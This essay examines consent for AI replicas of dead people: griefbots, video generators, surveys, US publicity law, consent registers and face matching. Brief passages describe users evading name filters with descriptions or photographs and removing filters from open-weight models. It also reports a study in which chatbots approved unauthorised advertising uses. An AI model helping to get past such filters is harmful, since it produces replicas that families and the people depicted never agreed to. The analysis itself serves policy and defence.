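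An opt-in puts the work of getting permission on the people who want to make the replica. A film studio can afford to look for an actor's heirs, and it usually needs a license from them anyway. In 2024, for example, the voice company ElevenLabs made agreements with the estates of Judy Garland and James Dean before offering their voices in its reading app. A student making a two-minute video about Malcolm X can't do the same. For many historical figures, nobody can give permission, so a company that requires it bans even accurate, respectful and lawful depictions of them.

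OpenAI's appeal to free speech was therefore a serious reason not to require permission for every dead person, but it is a weaker defense of what OpenAI allowed on Sora. The app already blocked living public figures unless they had made a cameo, and adding Kurt Cobain and Robin Williams to the same filter would presumably have been easy. The company would have had to decide how far back to go, and any line between Williams and Julius Caesar would be somewhat arbitrary. But OpenAI was better placed to draw that line before launch than Williams's daughter was to deal with the videos afterward. It also benefited from the videos, which drew attention to a new app.

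Under the two rules, wrongful refusals are easier to correct than wrongful approvals. If a filter wrongly refuses a student's documentary, the company can review the refusal and the student can finish the film a week late, but thousands of people may copy a degrading clip before the family complains. Users had sixteen days between Sora's launch and the block on depictions of King, even though his estate had one of the best-known names in the country. But wrongful refusals are easy to overlook. A grieving daughter may attract reporters, while a student whose prompt fails will probably just choose another topic.

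These considerations favor an opt-in rule for realistic video of people who died within living memory, with a quick way for documentary makers and satirists to challenge a refusal. They also favor allowing depictions of earlier historical figures without permission. For private people, the choice of default matters less than it seems to, because the software cannot identify a dead schoolteacher from a photograph. Under an opt-in rule, the uploader would simply tick a box promising to have permission, and the schoolteacher's family would still have to find out if the promise was false.

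A company's opt-out also does not change the law. Where a state's replica law applies, the maker of a replica needs the rights holder's consent, and an estate that never wrote to OpenAI has not consented by staying silent. Under the takedown system in the NO FAKES bill, rights holders would still have to find the first copy of a clip on a host's site. YouTube could reduce that burden without waiting for Congress by letting executors enroll the dead in its existing detection tool for living people.

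## Whose consent counts and what it covers

An executor who enrolled a dead actor in YouTube's detection tool would have to decide for each video whether the actor would have accepted the replica. Companies and legislators call such a decision "consent", but they use the word for several kinds of permission, some of which are very weak evidence of what the dead person wanted.

Medical ethics and data protection law use roughly the same test for valid consent. The person must understand what they are agreeing to (informed), agree freely (voluntary), agree to something in particular (specific) and be able to change their mind (revocable).

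Death affects some of these conditions more than others. A person cannot withdraw consent after dying. Whether they agreed freely depends on what happened while they were alive, although that may be hard to find out. A dying father, for example, might record his voice only because his children begged him to. Consent can also be specific if the person spells out who may use the replica and for what. Informed consent is harder, because nobody can foresee later technology. A woman who recorded her memoirs in 2010 could not have known that software would one day answer questions in her voice.

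People cannot withdraw their consent to a replica after they die. The same is true of a will, and courts still enforce wills, but a will mostly disposes of things its maker understood, such as a house, and the executor eventually finishes carrying it out. A replica that speaks freely can go on producing new sentences for decades, so losing the power to withdraw matters more for it than for a replica that replays recordings.

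Permission for a replica can come from four places:

- The person gives or refuses it while alive, which is advance consent.
- Someone else decides by asking what the dead person would have wanted. This is proxy consent by substituted judgment, a term from medicine.
- Heirs decide as owners, in their own interest, perhaps because they want money or comfort.
- Nobody decides, and the law or a company treats silence as permission. This is presumed consent.

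### People who decided for themselves

After John Vlahos received a terminal diagnosis, his son James recorded about twelve hour-long interviews with him, producing roughly 200 pages of transcript. James then built the "Dadbot", which matched a user's questions to scripted answers and to John's stories, jokes, songs and recordings. Because the bot mostly repeated what John had said, his participation in the interviews is good evidence of what he was willing to have it say. Shi and DiFranzo found no public document setting limits on his permission or naming who would control the bot later. The lack of one matters little for a bot that cannot improvise, but if James connected the same interviews to a modern language model, John's participation would not show that he had agreed to the result.

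Michael Bommer's consent was much more open-ended. He recorded his voice and answers about his life and views for Eternos, which combined its own model with language models from other companies so that the replica could give new replies. His consent was probably about as informed as anyone's could be at the time, but he could not assess the models that might later replace the ones Eternos used. Shi and DiFranzo cite a German report that the replica would belong to his wife, who could decide whether to delete it. This is a good partial answer to the problem of withdrawal, because someone he trusted can end the arrangement when he cannot.

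Robin Williams's trust reportedly bars the use of his likeness for 25 years after his death, until August 11, 2039. He died in 2014, before modern video generators existed, but that does little to weaken his refusal, because a person who wants no replicas at all doesn't need to know how the software will work. Someone who permits replicas accepts risks they can't yet see. There is therefore a good case for reading refusals broadly and permissions narrowly.

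The trust's terms can restrain the charity that holds Williams's publicity rights, but Sora's users never asked the charity for permission. Assuming Williams was domiciled in California, his postmortem right lasts until 2084, so the charity could license replicas for the 45 years after his ban ends in 2039. The end of the ban would not mean that he had consented to those replicas.

People may also leave a replica behind without planning to. Morris and Brubaker describe a busy professional who has an AI agent answer minor emails in her style. If the agent keeps running after she dies, it becomes a generative ghost. Her consent to let it reschedule meetings does not cover consoling her husband.

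### People who left the decision to others

Val Kilmer's estate authorized his AI performance in *As Deep as the Grave*, and it had unusually good evidence of what he would have wanted. He had accepted the part, and in 2021 he had worked with the company Sonantic on an AI model of his voice, which throat cancer had damaged. Someone applying substituted judgment could reasonably conclude that he would have approved.

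But publicity law generally does not require an estate to reason this way. Heirs may license a replica for the fee. If Kilmer's estate approved a comedy he had never heard of, the evidence about his wishes would be much weaker, yet the producers could describe the permission in the same words. Viewers can infer from the credit "with the consent of the estate" that the film is probably lawful, but little else.

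Even relatives who sincerely try to speak for someone often misjudge what that person would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which medical treatments they would want and their chosen or likely decision-makers tried to predict the answers. The predictions were right 68 percent of the time. Families have probably talked about AI replicas even less than about life support, so their predictions about replicas may be less accurate.

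The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, at first used an AI version of him privately, to hear his voice again. It later became part of their campaign for gun control, and in 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it publicly, as Spitale and Germani recount. The parents' grief is a strong reason to let them use the replica at home, but a weaker reason to let it answer a journalist's questions about gun laws, because the audience hears those answers as Joaquin's. The parents can campaign just as freely in their own names. A proxy should need better evidence of the dead person's wishes the more people the replica reaches and the more it says that the person never said.

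Many people leave no evidence of whether they would have agreed to be simulated. Joshua Barbeau's fiancée died eight years before he simulated her, when hardly anyone had thought about griefbots. Her silence cannot count as permission, because nobody had asked her. Silence may be slightly better evidence of consent for people who die in 2050, if by then everyone knows about replicas and has an easy way to refuse them.

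### Consent from the user as well

In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) argue for a principle of mutual consent, under which a griefbot needs agreement from both the data donor, the dead person whose messages and recordings go into the bot, and the "service interactant", who is meant to talk to it. They distinguish both from the data recipient, who holds the donor's material after the death.

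"Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars" uses an invented company called Stay to illustrate why the people who will interact with a bot should also consent to it. Henry, who is 67 and dying, secretly builds a bot of himself to say goodbye to his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, and to let his grandchildren get to know him. A few days after the funeral, the company emails Rebecca and Simon a link to it. Simon ignores the email and receives a stream of reminders, some of them written by the bot. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, then exhausting. When she asks the company to deactivate the bot, it refuses because Henry prepaid for twenty years.

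Henry's advance consent was excellent, so the bot would have satisfied a rule that required only the donor's consent. Under mutual consent, the company would have had to ask Rebecca and Simon before the bot contacted them, and they could have stopped at any time. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would also keep griefbots off social media and other public digital spaces, except those of historical public figures, and allow only adults to use them. In another of their scenarios, a dying mother helps train a bot for her eight-year-old son, who is too young for his agreement to protect him and is later confused when the bot describes meeting him in person.

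The proposal is strict about users' consent but surprisingly lenient about donors'. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska reject a ban on re-creating relatives without the donor's consent, partly because companies would struggle to verify that consent. They suggest that the software prompt customers to think about the donor's wishes, for instance by asking whether they ever discussed what kind of remembrance the donor wanted. Some customers might reconsider, but those who have already decided will click through, so on the donor's side mutual consent then requires only that the customer be reminded of the donor's wishes.

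Consent is difficult to verify, but companies could do more than rely on the customer's conscience. Some services already work only with people who record themselves. Others could ask for a signed statement and, if none exists, limit what the bot may do. The difficulty of verification is a better reason for a cautious default than for leaving the decision to the customer.

Mutual consent also leaves out people who are neither donor nor user, such as a sister who never opens the app but whose secrets are in it. Nor does it fully settle Henry's case. Simon's refusal is a conclusive reason to stop emailing him, but not obviously a reason to delete a bot that Henry's grandchildren might want when they are grown. A company could honor both wishes by storing the bot and stopping its messages, though somebody would have to decide how long to keep it.

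### What people say they want

The best-known test of public opinion is a survey experiment that the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki ran in August 2023 with 222 US adults from an online panel. Participants read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to resurrect her as a "virtual android" from the texts, recordings and images she left.

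Respondents first judged whether this was socially acceptable when nobody knew Catherine's wishes, and then when her parents had agreed. They also said how they would feel in her place and in her parents' place. Finally, Iwasaki told each respondent, at random, either that Catherine had agreed to a resurrection or that she had objected, and asked again whether it was acceptable. The table groups answers on a five-point scale.

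| Situation | Unacceptable, or would disagree | Neutral | Acceptable, or would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes are unknown | 76.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Her parents have agreed | 56.8% | 16.2% | 27.0% |
| She had objected | 88.9% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| She had agreed | 25.4% | 16.7% | 57.9% |
| Respondent imagines being Catherine | 58.6% | 13.5% | 27.9% |
| Respondent imagines being her parents | 66.2% | 17.1% | 16.7% |

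Catherine's own decision changed people's judgments by about two points on the five-point scale. Her parents' agreement helped much less. People judged her silence almost the same way as her refusal, which weighs against treating silence as permission.

Iwasaki also built a simple model of the choice between the two defaults. Suppose that recording a wish costs a person *e* in time, money and unpleasant thoughts, and that a replica would be worth *b* to that person, where *b* is negative for people who dislike the idea. If silence means refusal, only people with *b* above *e* bother to consent. If silence means permission, only people with *b* below −*e* bother to refuse. Everyone in between says nothing under either rule, so the default decides for them. In words, the model gives:

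Advantage of treating silence as refusal = *e* × (share who would have to refuse − share who would have to consent) − total benefit from replicas of the people who stay silent under both rules

The total benefit includes what relatives gain. When most people dislike the idea of being depicted by AI after death, treating silence as refusal means fewer people have to record their wishes.

Among 1,000 people like Iwasaki's respondents, about 586 would object to a replica of themselves and 279 would agree to one. If one in ten of each group recorded their wishes, treating silence as permission would leave about 527 objectors unprotected, while treating it as refusal would deny a replica to about 251 people who would have agreed. The second mistake affects less than half as many people, and none of them is replicated against their will.

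The model's weak point is its estimate of how much relatives benefit. Iwasaki expects the benefit to be small when the person would have objected, and suggests that relatives who badly want a replica could pay the person to agree. Catherine's friends could not have done that, because she died without warning. A mourner may also value a griefbot greatly without knowing that the dead person would have hated it. Jack Manning, who led the study in which 16 bereaved people tried two chatbots, told the University of Colorado Boulder that he had expected discomfort but "People thought it was amazing." A rule on consent has to take account of both his participants, who were judging bots of people they missed, and Iwasaki's, who were judging strangers and themselves.

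Iwasaki did not include a control group that learned nothing new about Catherine's wishes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of her agreement from that of her objection. It also used only one story, about friends and an "android". Participants might have responded more favorably to a widow who wants a chatbot with her husband's recipes.

Newer surveys mostly point the same way, but their questions differ. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) polled 1,106 US adult citizens in October 2025. Eighteen percent found it acceptable for filmmakers to use AI for "Re-creating actors who are deceased", 59 percent found it unacceptable, and 23 percent were unsure. The question did not mention permission. The same share, 18 percent, accepted an AI character in a role that a human would normally play, so some of the opposition is probably to AI replacing actors rather than to depicting the dead.

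Private replicas are not much more popular. The estate-planning company Willful found that 76 percent of respondents in Ontario would not want their partner turned into a griefbot, and 6 percent would want to keep chatting with one, according to Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one*. Younger people may be more open to the idea. In the ed-tech company EduBrain's survey of 1,000 people from each of three generations, 33 percent of millennials wanted to preserve themselves with AI, compared with 25 percent of Gen Z and 10 percent of Gen X, Government Technology reported.

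*Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* reports a nationwide US survey in which the public broadly supported educational uses and memorials controlled by the family, but overwhelmingly rejected commercial and political uses, even by relatives. The support for family memorials is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 27 percent accepted Catherine's resurrection after her parents agreed. The most likely explanation is that people react differently to a family memorial than to an android ordered by friends.

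The paper proposes that probate courts presume that relatives may use a person's digital remains for family memorials and education. Evidence that the person objected could overturn the presumption. Every other use would need explicit consent. Under this rule, a schoolteacher's widow could build a private griefbot of him if he had said nothing, but his son could not license his voice to a tutoring company. The rule fits the surveys better than a single default does, and it puts the strictest requirement on the uses that spread furthest. Its main risk is that "memorial" could come to include a public avatar that gives interviews, so the presumption should cover only private use by people who have chosen it.

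### Organ donation and posthumous reproduction

Organ donation is the obvious comparison because it also depends on what people said about their bodies before they died. Some countries presume consent unless a person opts out. In the United States, people opt in by registering, and a registered donor's decision generally binds the family. If someone dies without deciding, relatives can usually authorize a donation. Replica laws could take the same middle course for private uses, letting the family decide when the person left no instructions.

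The research on defaults also suggests that survey answers may not predict real choices. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 82 percent of people agreed to be donors when that was the default, compared with 42 percent when they had to opt in, but their choices were hypothetical. *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (Kessler and Roth, 2025) found that when people could change their real donor status, requiring a yes or no answer was no more effective than simply letting them opt in, although earlier research on hypothetical choices had suggested otherwise. A replica company that makes every customer tick "yes" or "no" may therefore gain less consent than it expects, and Iwasaki's respondents might choose differently on a real form.

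Presumed consent is easier to justify for organ donation than for AI replicas of the dead. The main argument for it is that a patient may die without a kidney, which doesn't apply to griefbots. Surgeons also have to act within hours, while a family can wait a year before deciding on a replica. Most Americans support organ donation, so presuming consent would match what most of them want, whereas most of Iwasaki's respondents opposed their own digital resurrection. A donor can also understand fairly well what a transplant involves, but a replica could later be used in ways the person didn't foresee, such as endorsing products.

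Using a dead person's sperm or eggs to have a child is a closer parallel in some ways, since it creates something new that lasts for decades. In 1995 British doctors took sperm from Stephen Blood, who was in a coma with meningitis, at the request of his wife, Diane. He had not given the written consent that British law required for its use. In 1997 the Court of Appeal made it possible for her to have treatment in Belgium but left the written consent requirement in place in Britain. Israel's attorney general took the opposite approach in 2003, with guidelines that presume a man would have wanted his partner to have his child.

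Diane Blood, who conceived using her late husband's sperm, said that the couple had planned to have children. A proxy should look for this kind of specific evidence. Consent matters more for a replica than for a child conceived this way, because the replica speaks as the dead person, whose identity is the whole product, while the child grows up to be a separate person with no duty to speak for the father. A mistaken approval is easier to undo for a replica, because it has no interests of its own that would stop the family from deleting it, provided that nobody has copied it.

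### Other people's words

Even full consent from the dead person does not cover other people's words or private information. A woman's text messages include her friends' replies, and her own messages may describe a friend's divorce or a brother's drinking. Deleting the friends' replies would leave the secrets in her own messages. It might also make the griefbot worse, since "Yes, but don't tell Mom" means little without the question before it.

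The purpose for which someone shared their words also matters. Spitale and Germani observe that a person might be happy for relatives to read their diary after they die but not for an AI to generate new statements from it. Similarly, someone who wrote to a friend in confidence accepted that she would read the letter, and perhaps that her husband would find it one day. That doesn't mean the writer agreed to let a chatbot use the letter after her death and discuss it with her grandchildren.

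Requiring consent from every correspondent would make most griefbots impossible, because an ordinary phone contains messages from hundreds of people. A more workable rule would let a widower use his own conversations with his wife for a bot that only he can open, because it would reveal nothing he doesn't already know. If he wants to add her messages to other people, or to let others use the bot, he should ask the people whose private affairs this would reveal.

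Shi and DiFranzo use the example of a pet to show that such disputes arise even when the subject has no wishes to consult. If two people looked after a dog together and one uses their shared photographs to make it "talk", the other may like the photographs but hate the speech. The dog could never have consented, but the second owner still has a reasonable claim to be asked.

### Should a replica expire?

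More people may imitate a dead person once the publicity right expires, but an operator whose permission to run a replica expires has to switch it off or ask again.

An expiry date is a crude substitute for the power to withdraw consent. Bommer can't hear what his replica says in 2035 and change his mind, so somebody should at least have to reconsider on his behalf. His consent also becomes less informed with every new model. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest retiring bots automatically after a period of inactivity, as Google does with accounts unused for at least two years. This would clear away abandoned bots, but it is a poor test of consent. A bot that the dead person would have hated might survive because it is popular, and a daughter who visits her father's bot only on major anniversaries might lose it.

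It makes more sense to let different permissions last for different lengths of time. Recordings a person made for their descendants need no expiry date, because they will not change. Permission to generate new speech could lapse after a fixed period, perhaps ten years, or whenever the company makes a major change to the model, unless someone the dead person chose renews it. If Bommer's wife let that permission lapse, his descendants could still listen to the answers he recorded about his life, but the replica could no longer generate opinions about the news.

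## Ways to record and enforce consent

A person's consent terms limit what strangers do with their likeness only if the strangers can find those terms and have some reason to obey them. Michael Bommer's wife can control his replica because Eternos knows who she is, but a stranger with a clip of his voice has no easy way to learn what he agreed to.

The table compares eight ways of recording or enforcing consent. A "maker" is anyone who wants to create a replica, and "limits" means conditions such as "documentaries but not advertisements".

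| Mechanism | Can a maker find it? | Does it bind strangers? | Does it cover private people? | Can it express limits? | Who pays for enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will or trust | Rarely | Only through a right the law recognizes | In some states | Yes, in detail | The estate |
| Performer's contract | Only if the maker signed it | No | Rarely | Yes | The performer, heirs or union |
| California's register of heirs' claims | Yes | Not by itself | No | No | The heirs |
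| Account settings | No | No | Yes | A few fixed choices | Mostly the account company |
| Register of refusals (proposed) | Yes | Only if makers must check it | Yes, if they register | Yes | Undecided |
| Block list at an AI generator | On trying to use the generator | Only that generator's users | Rarely | Hardly | The AI company, after families ask |
| Face and voice matching | No | People who upload to that site | Only if someone enrolls them | No | The site |
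| Provenance mark | While it stays on the file | No | Yes | Not usually | Whoever adds and checks it |

### Wills and trusts

A will or trust can be as specific about AI depictions as its maker likes. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026), an estate-planning primer, recommends a clause that expressly grants or denies permission for "synthetic media generation" or "AI persona replication". It also suggests naming a digital executor who can manage, pause or delete a replica, so that children who disagree don't spend years in court. People who want a replica should set aside money for it, since the company may delete it if the payments stop.

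These instructions bind the executor and trustees, but enforcing them against anyone else requires a right that survives death. Massachusetts and Wisconsin recognize no such right, according to *A Right to Be Left Dead*. Suppose an actor domiciled in Boston leaves his publicity rights to his sister and tells her to refuse every replica. His right ends when he dies, so she has no right with which to enforce his instructions. Marilyn Monroe's heirs were in a similar position. The sister might still be able to use Washington's law against sales in that state. The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right that the actor could leave to her by will wherever he lived.

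Even where the right exists, a clause may not hold as long as its author hoped. *A Right to Be Left Dead* reports that experts think Robin Williams's 25-year ban may not prevent exploitation, because the managers of the charity that holds his rights have their own legal duties.

Private griefbots are even harder to control through a will. A mother could leave her son an inheritance on the condition that he not build one, but someone would have to find out that he had and take him to court.

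### Performers' contracts

California's AB 2602 limits what a studio can do with a vague replica clause in a performer's contract. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, where the law now sits, such a clause is unenforceable for new replica performances recorded since January 1, 2025 if all of the following are true:

- The clause allows a replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person.
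- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and those uses don't fit the contract and the basic character of what the performer recorded.
- The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms clearly stated in a signed document, nor a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas.

Under the statute, a vague clause can still be enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it and the commercial terms are clear. The law is therefore weaker than in the summary by the Joint Policy Committee (2024), which bargains with performers' unions for advertisers and said the law requires a reasonably specific description.

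California's law applies to old contracts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *State laws regulating AI in entertainment industry* (2025) explains that New York's counterpart covers only contracts signed or changed on or after January 1, 2025, whereas California's depends on when the replica performs. An actor who signed away the rights to "simulated" performances in 1998 without a lawyer may therefore have a defense in California but not in New York.

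His heirs are less certain to have one. A studio could argue that the law does not apply because a dead actor would not "otherwise have performed" anything in person. The heirs could answer that the condition describes what the clause permits, and that the clause permitted replacing him while he was alive. The heirs' reading is better, since a studio should not gain rights from an actor's death, but the legislature could have settled the point by mentioning death.

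The 2023 film and television contract of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, covers consent after a performer's death. Consent that a performer gave while alive continues after death unless the performer limited it. If the performer had not consented, the producer must ask whoever represents the performer's rights. If the producer cannot find that person, it must ask the union, which is valuable for actors who leave no family. The contract was due to expire on June 30, 2026, and later terms may differ.

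NO FAKES would go further than AB 2602 for people without a union agreement on replicas. The U.S. Senate committee's text limits a license signed by a living adult to ten years and requires a reasonably specific description of the uses, even if the performer had a lawyer. But a finished film can stay in circulation on the license's terms after the license ends. MultiState reports that some 2026 state bills would instead require legal counsel for replica agreements.

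A contract still binds only the people who sign it, and even if it is perfectly drafted, other people with voice-cloning tools may not know it exists.

### California's register and the law on digital accounts

California runs a public register of people who claim a dead celebrity's publicity rights. Anyone can search it online and view an image of each form. According to the California Secretary of State's *Secretary Padilla Announces Upgraded Search Tool for Successors-in-Interest Filings* (2017), a claim must give the celebrity's name and date of death, the claimant's name and address, and the interest claimed. The announcement also says that anyone who wants to use a dead celebrity's likeness commercially must register first, but the statute requires registration only to recover damages.

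An honest film producer can use the register to find out whom to ask for consent. The register does not show what the dead person wanted, and an entry may not show whether the heir is willing to license the likeness.

A different set of rules governs the emails, photos and messages from which someone might build a griefbot. Nearly all states have passed the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which sets out when companies may give an executor or other representative access to a dead user's accounts. Instructions the user left through the company's own online tool take priority, followed by those in a will and then the company's terms of service.

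*A Right to Be Left Dead* criticizes the act for leaving the design of these tools to the companies. Google lets users arrange for automatic deletion, but the act does not require any company to offer that choice or make it easy to find. If a user chooses nothing, Google may keep or delete the account's data after two years of inactivity, and Meta decides "case-by-case", according to Tech Policy Press' *Big tech is becoming the executor of the dead*. Meta also has a patent on simulating a dead user's activity.

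AI services are further behind. *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) reviewed the privacy policies of several chatbots and companion apps and found that their deletion controls were designed for living users. A user can delete conversations while alive but usually can't arrange for the company to delete them at death.

Better settings would help, but the uniform act governs files, not likenesses. It can determine whether a daughter may download her father's email, but not whether she may feed the messages already on her phone into a chatbot, or whether a stranger may clone the father's voice from a wedding video.

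### A national register of refusals

No US government register appears to let people record that they want no replica after death. California has something similar for personal data, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). A resident sends one verified request, which goes to every registered data broker (a business that sells personal information about people it has no direct relationship with). More than 155,000 Californians had used DROP by early 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *California gives residents new control over who profits from their personal data* (2026), and brokers had to start processing the requests that August. Annual fees fund the brokers' registry, according to a presentation by CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency.

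A similar design for replicas would spare the schoolteacher's widow from writing to 20 generators separately, and the companies could pay for it. But DROP's orders go to businesses that the state has already identified. A replica register would also have to reach makers that nobody has identified, and people would have to use it before they died or authorize someone to use it after their death.

A register could hold conditions as well as refusals. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, propose one that a generator would check before it makes anything. Their example is a request for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes:

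1. One AI agent picks out the song and the singer from the user's prompt.
2. Another looks both up in the register. Grimes's entry allows her voice with a user's original material, and the song has no entry.
3. The generator refuses, because Grimes did not permit her voice on existing songs and a missing entry counts as a refusal.
4. The user learns why and can try again with an original song.

Rights holders could change or withdraw their consent, or let it expire. A dead singer's entry in the register might allow documentaries, forbid advertisements and name a niece to ask about everything else. Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony's AI research company, expect people to try to trick the register. They also concede that nobody knows who should run it, how it would work under different countries' laws, or whether AI companies would join.

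To recognize private people, the register would need a record of their faces or voices, which is the same problem a company's opt-out has. It could store numerical summaries instead of photographs, but those might still be useful to a thief.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems would obey such a register. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) tested five systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, by giving them a photograph or altered image of Ren, a request to use it and a written record of consent. When the instructions stated that use required valid permission, the systems approved none of 540 requests that lacked it, including those where Ren had withdrawn consent or had agreed only to another purpose.

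Ren then removed the rule and asked the systems to write an advertising brief. In the 75 cases without valid permission, they complied 12 times, but never when the record showed a refusal or withdrawal. An explicit refusal therefore seems to protect people better than a blank record, which is a good reason to let people file refusals. The study involved one living person, and the systems wrote text or made decisions instead of generating video, so the results don't establish how often a commercial generator would fail.

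### What a generator can block, and what it cannot

A block at the generator is the only mechanism here that can prevent a clip from being made. But users can often get around a name filter by describing the person or uploading a photograph, and catching the photograph requires comparing faces. A simple block also stops lawful documentaries.

Open-weight models are mostly beyond its reach. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can put a filter in the software, but a user with modest skills can remove it. Nobody can add the name of someone who dies in 2030 to a copy that a stranger downloaded in 2026. Removing the dead person from the training data would not help much either, because current cloning systems can work from a short clip that the user supplies.

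The law can still apply to people who publish replicas, sites that host them and companies that use them in advertising. Tennessee's law and NO FAKES could also cover tools built to copy one particular person. If someone makes a replica with an open model and never shows it to anybody, no one else is likely to find out.

### Matching faces and voices on hosts

A hosting site can compare new uploads with the faces and voices of people on a list. Even a very accurate system produces many mistakes when true replicas are rare. Suppose a site receives 10 million uploads a day, of which 1,000 are replicas of people on the list. The system detects 95 percent of the replicas and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else:

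Replicas found = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False alarms = 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999

The system misses 50 replicas, and only about 9 percent of the videos it flags are replicas. If the site deleted every flagged video, it would remove more than ten videos that aren't replicas for each one that is.

People therefore have to review the flags. At two minutes each, 10,949 flags take about 365 hours, which would require roughly 46 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. If the reviewers mistakenly upheld 2 percent of the false alarms, about 200 people a day would lose a video that broke no rules, so the site would also need an appeals process.

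False matches are harder to limit when the list includes private people. Suppose a site receives 10 million uploads a day, each containing one face, and compares each face with everyone on the list. If 1,000 celebrities are enrolled and one comparison in a million is wrong, the site gets about 10,000 false matches a day. With a million people enrolled, it would need an error rate of one in a billion to keep the number the same.

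A correct face match also doesn't settle most of the legal question. Face matching identifies a dead singer in real concert footage as well as in fakes, so the site needs another test to tell them apart. A reviewer then has to decide whether a replica is licensed or is a parody that needs no license.

NO FAKES would not require this kind of search. Its rule on later copies of a reported clip covers only files that match the clip's digital fingerprint, so it would not cover a new video that a stranger makes by running the generator again, which would have a different fingerprint.

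### Provenance is not permission

Provenance marks record where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, for example, software can attach a cryptographically signed history of how someone made and edited an image. This can help a site tell real concert footage of a dead singer from a fake. But a file's history can be complete and accurate even if nobody asked the singer's heirs for consent.

Ren's experiment shows how a system can confuse the two. With the permission rule in force and no consent on record, the five systems approved none of 29 advertising requests. When Ren added a record of the image's origin, they approved 5 of 30, and when that record also named the requester as the file's copyright owner, they approved 8 of 30. All 13 approvals involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren. The systems reasoned that the rule did not apply because an AI-generated image did not show a real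 person. They approved no requests when the subject had refused, whatever the origin record contained.

The mistake matters because a replica is always an artificial image of a real person. New York's advertising law separates the question of whether an image is artificial from whether it shows a real person. Since June 2026 it has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", which it defines as digital humans whom viewers would not recognize as any real person. A replica of a dead singer falls outside that definition, and her heirs' consent is a separate matter. Ren recommends that systems first identify whose likeness an image shows and then check where the image came from. A provenance record could also point to an entry in a consent register, so the next user would at least know where to look for consent.

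### From a signed statement to a removed video

Suppose a famous singer and a schoolteacher both sign a statement that says "I do not want anyone to make a replica of me." Both die in Los Angeles in March 2028. In 2030 a stranger makes videos in which each of them confesses to stealing from a charity, and posts the videos on a large video site. Assume Congress has not passed NO FAKES.

1. **The statement.** The singer's lawyer put hers in a trust that also holds her publicity rights. The teacher put his in his will. His case breaks here, because his likeness had none of the commercial value that California requires. His widow inherits his wish but no publicity right.
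2. **The public record.** The singer's trustee registers a claim with the state. The stranger could find the trustee's address but not the refusal, and never looks. The widow has no right to register.
3. **The generator.** The trustee has asked the big AI companies to block the singer. The stranger uses an open-weight model, so the chain breaks for both.
4. **Discovery.** The singer's fans report her video within hours, and the trustee pays a company to look for others. Nobody is looking for the teacher. A former student recognizes him five weeks later and calls his widow.
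5. **The complaint.** The trustee can cite California's replica law, although the site may answer that Section 230 protects it from state publicity claims. The widow depends on the site's own rules. YouTube's privacy process might help her, but a site without one can ignore her.
6. **Removal.** Suppose the site deletes both videos. Other users have already copied the singer's to four more sites, and the stranger can generate a new version of either. The chain breaks again for both.
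7. **The lawsuit.** The trustee can seek at least $10,000 and legal fees, but first has to identify the stranger, who may live abroad. The widow has no publicity claim to bring.

NO FAKES would fix several of these problems. The widow would have a right until March 2038, and a site that ignored a valid notice from her could owe damages. She could ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the uploader without first filing a lawsuit. If she won in court, the stranger would have to pay her reasonable legal fees, while she would owe the stranger's only if she had sued in bad faith. These fee rules matter a great deal to someone living on a teacher's pension. But the bill would not help her discover the video or stop someone from making another with an open-weight model.

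### Deleting the data or controlling the replica

*The Law of Digital Resurrection* (Haneman, 2025) mainly proposes a right to delete a dead person's data, rather than a power to control replicas through a will. The right would last about 12 months after death, according to Blanquivioletas, a news site. Victoria Haneman, a law professor, thinks existing law probably gives enough protection against unauthorized commercial replicas.

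Deletion suits the schoolteacher better than publicity law does, because it doesn't depend on fame and a griefbot that imitates how he wrote needs many of his messages. Deletion is much less useful against a voice clone, since one forgotten voicemail may be enough to make one. It does little for the singer, whose recordings are widely available. A family may also lose letters and photographs it would have treasured, and a grieving widow could easily miss a 12-month deadline, or meet it and later regret the deletion.

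Haneman's confidence in existing commercial protections is reasonable for a singer domiciled in California, but less so for the Boston actor, whose sister has no Massachusetts publicity right to use against an advertiser.

Van Kempen and colleagues propose a "digital will" in which people choose whether companies delete, keep, share or sell their data. A company that receives a deletion request would have 30 days to erase the data, and a similar period to remove the data's influence from AI models and report back to a contact the person chose. They did not test whether companies could do this reliably.

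*A Right to Be Left Dead* would require online companies to offer a clear option to delete everything at death. It also suggests that state registers record when someone has abandoned the right, so that artists know whose likeness is free to use. The same registers could record refusals, though the paper's proposed right covers only people who used their identity commercially. *Postmortem Privacy* would protect everyone, but it relies more on representatives and courts than on a publicly searchable system.

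| Proposal | Can a maker find it? | Does it bind strangers? | Does it cover private people? | Can it express limits? | Who pays for enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haneman's right of deletion | No | Companies that hold the data, but not everyone with a copy | Yes | Very little | Probably those companies and the estate |
| Van Kempen and colleagues' digital will | No | Companies that hold the data | Yes | Yes | Mostly those companies |
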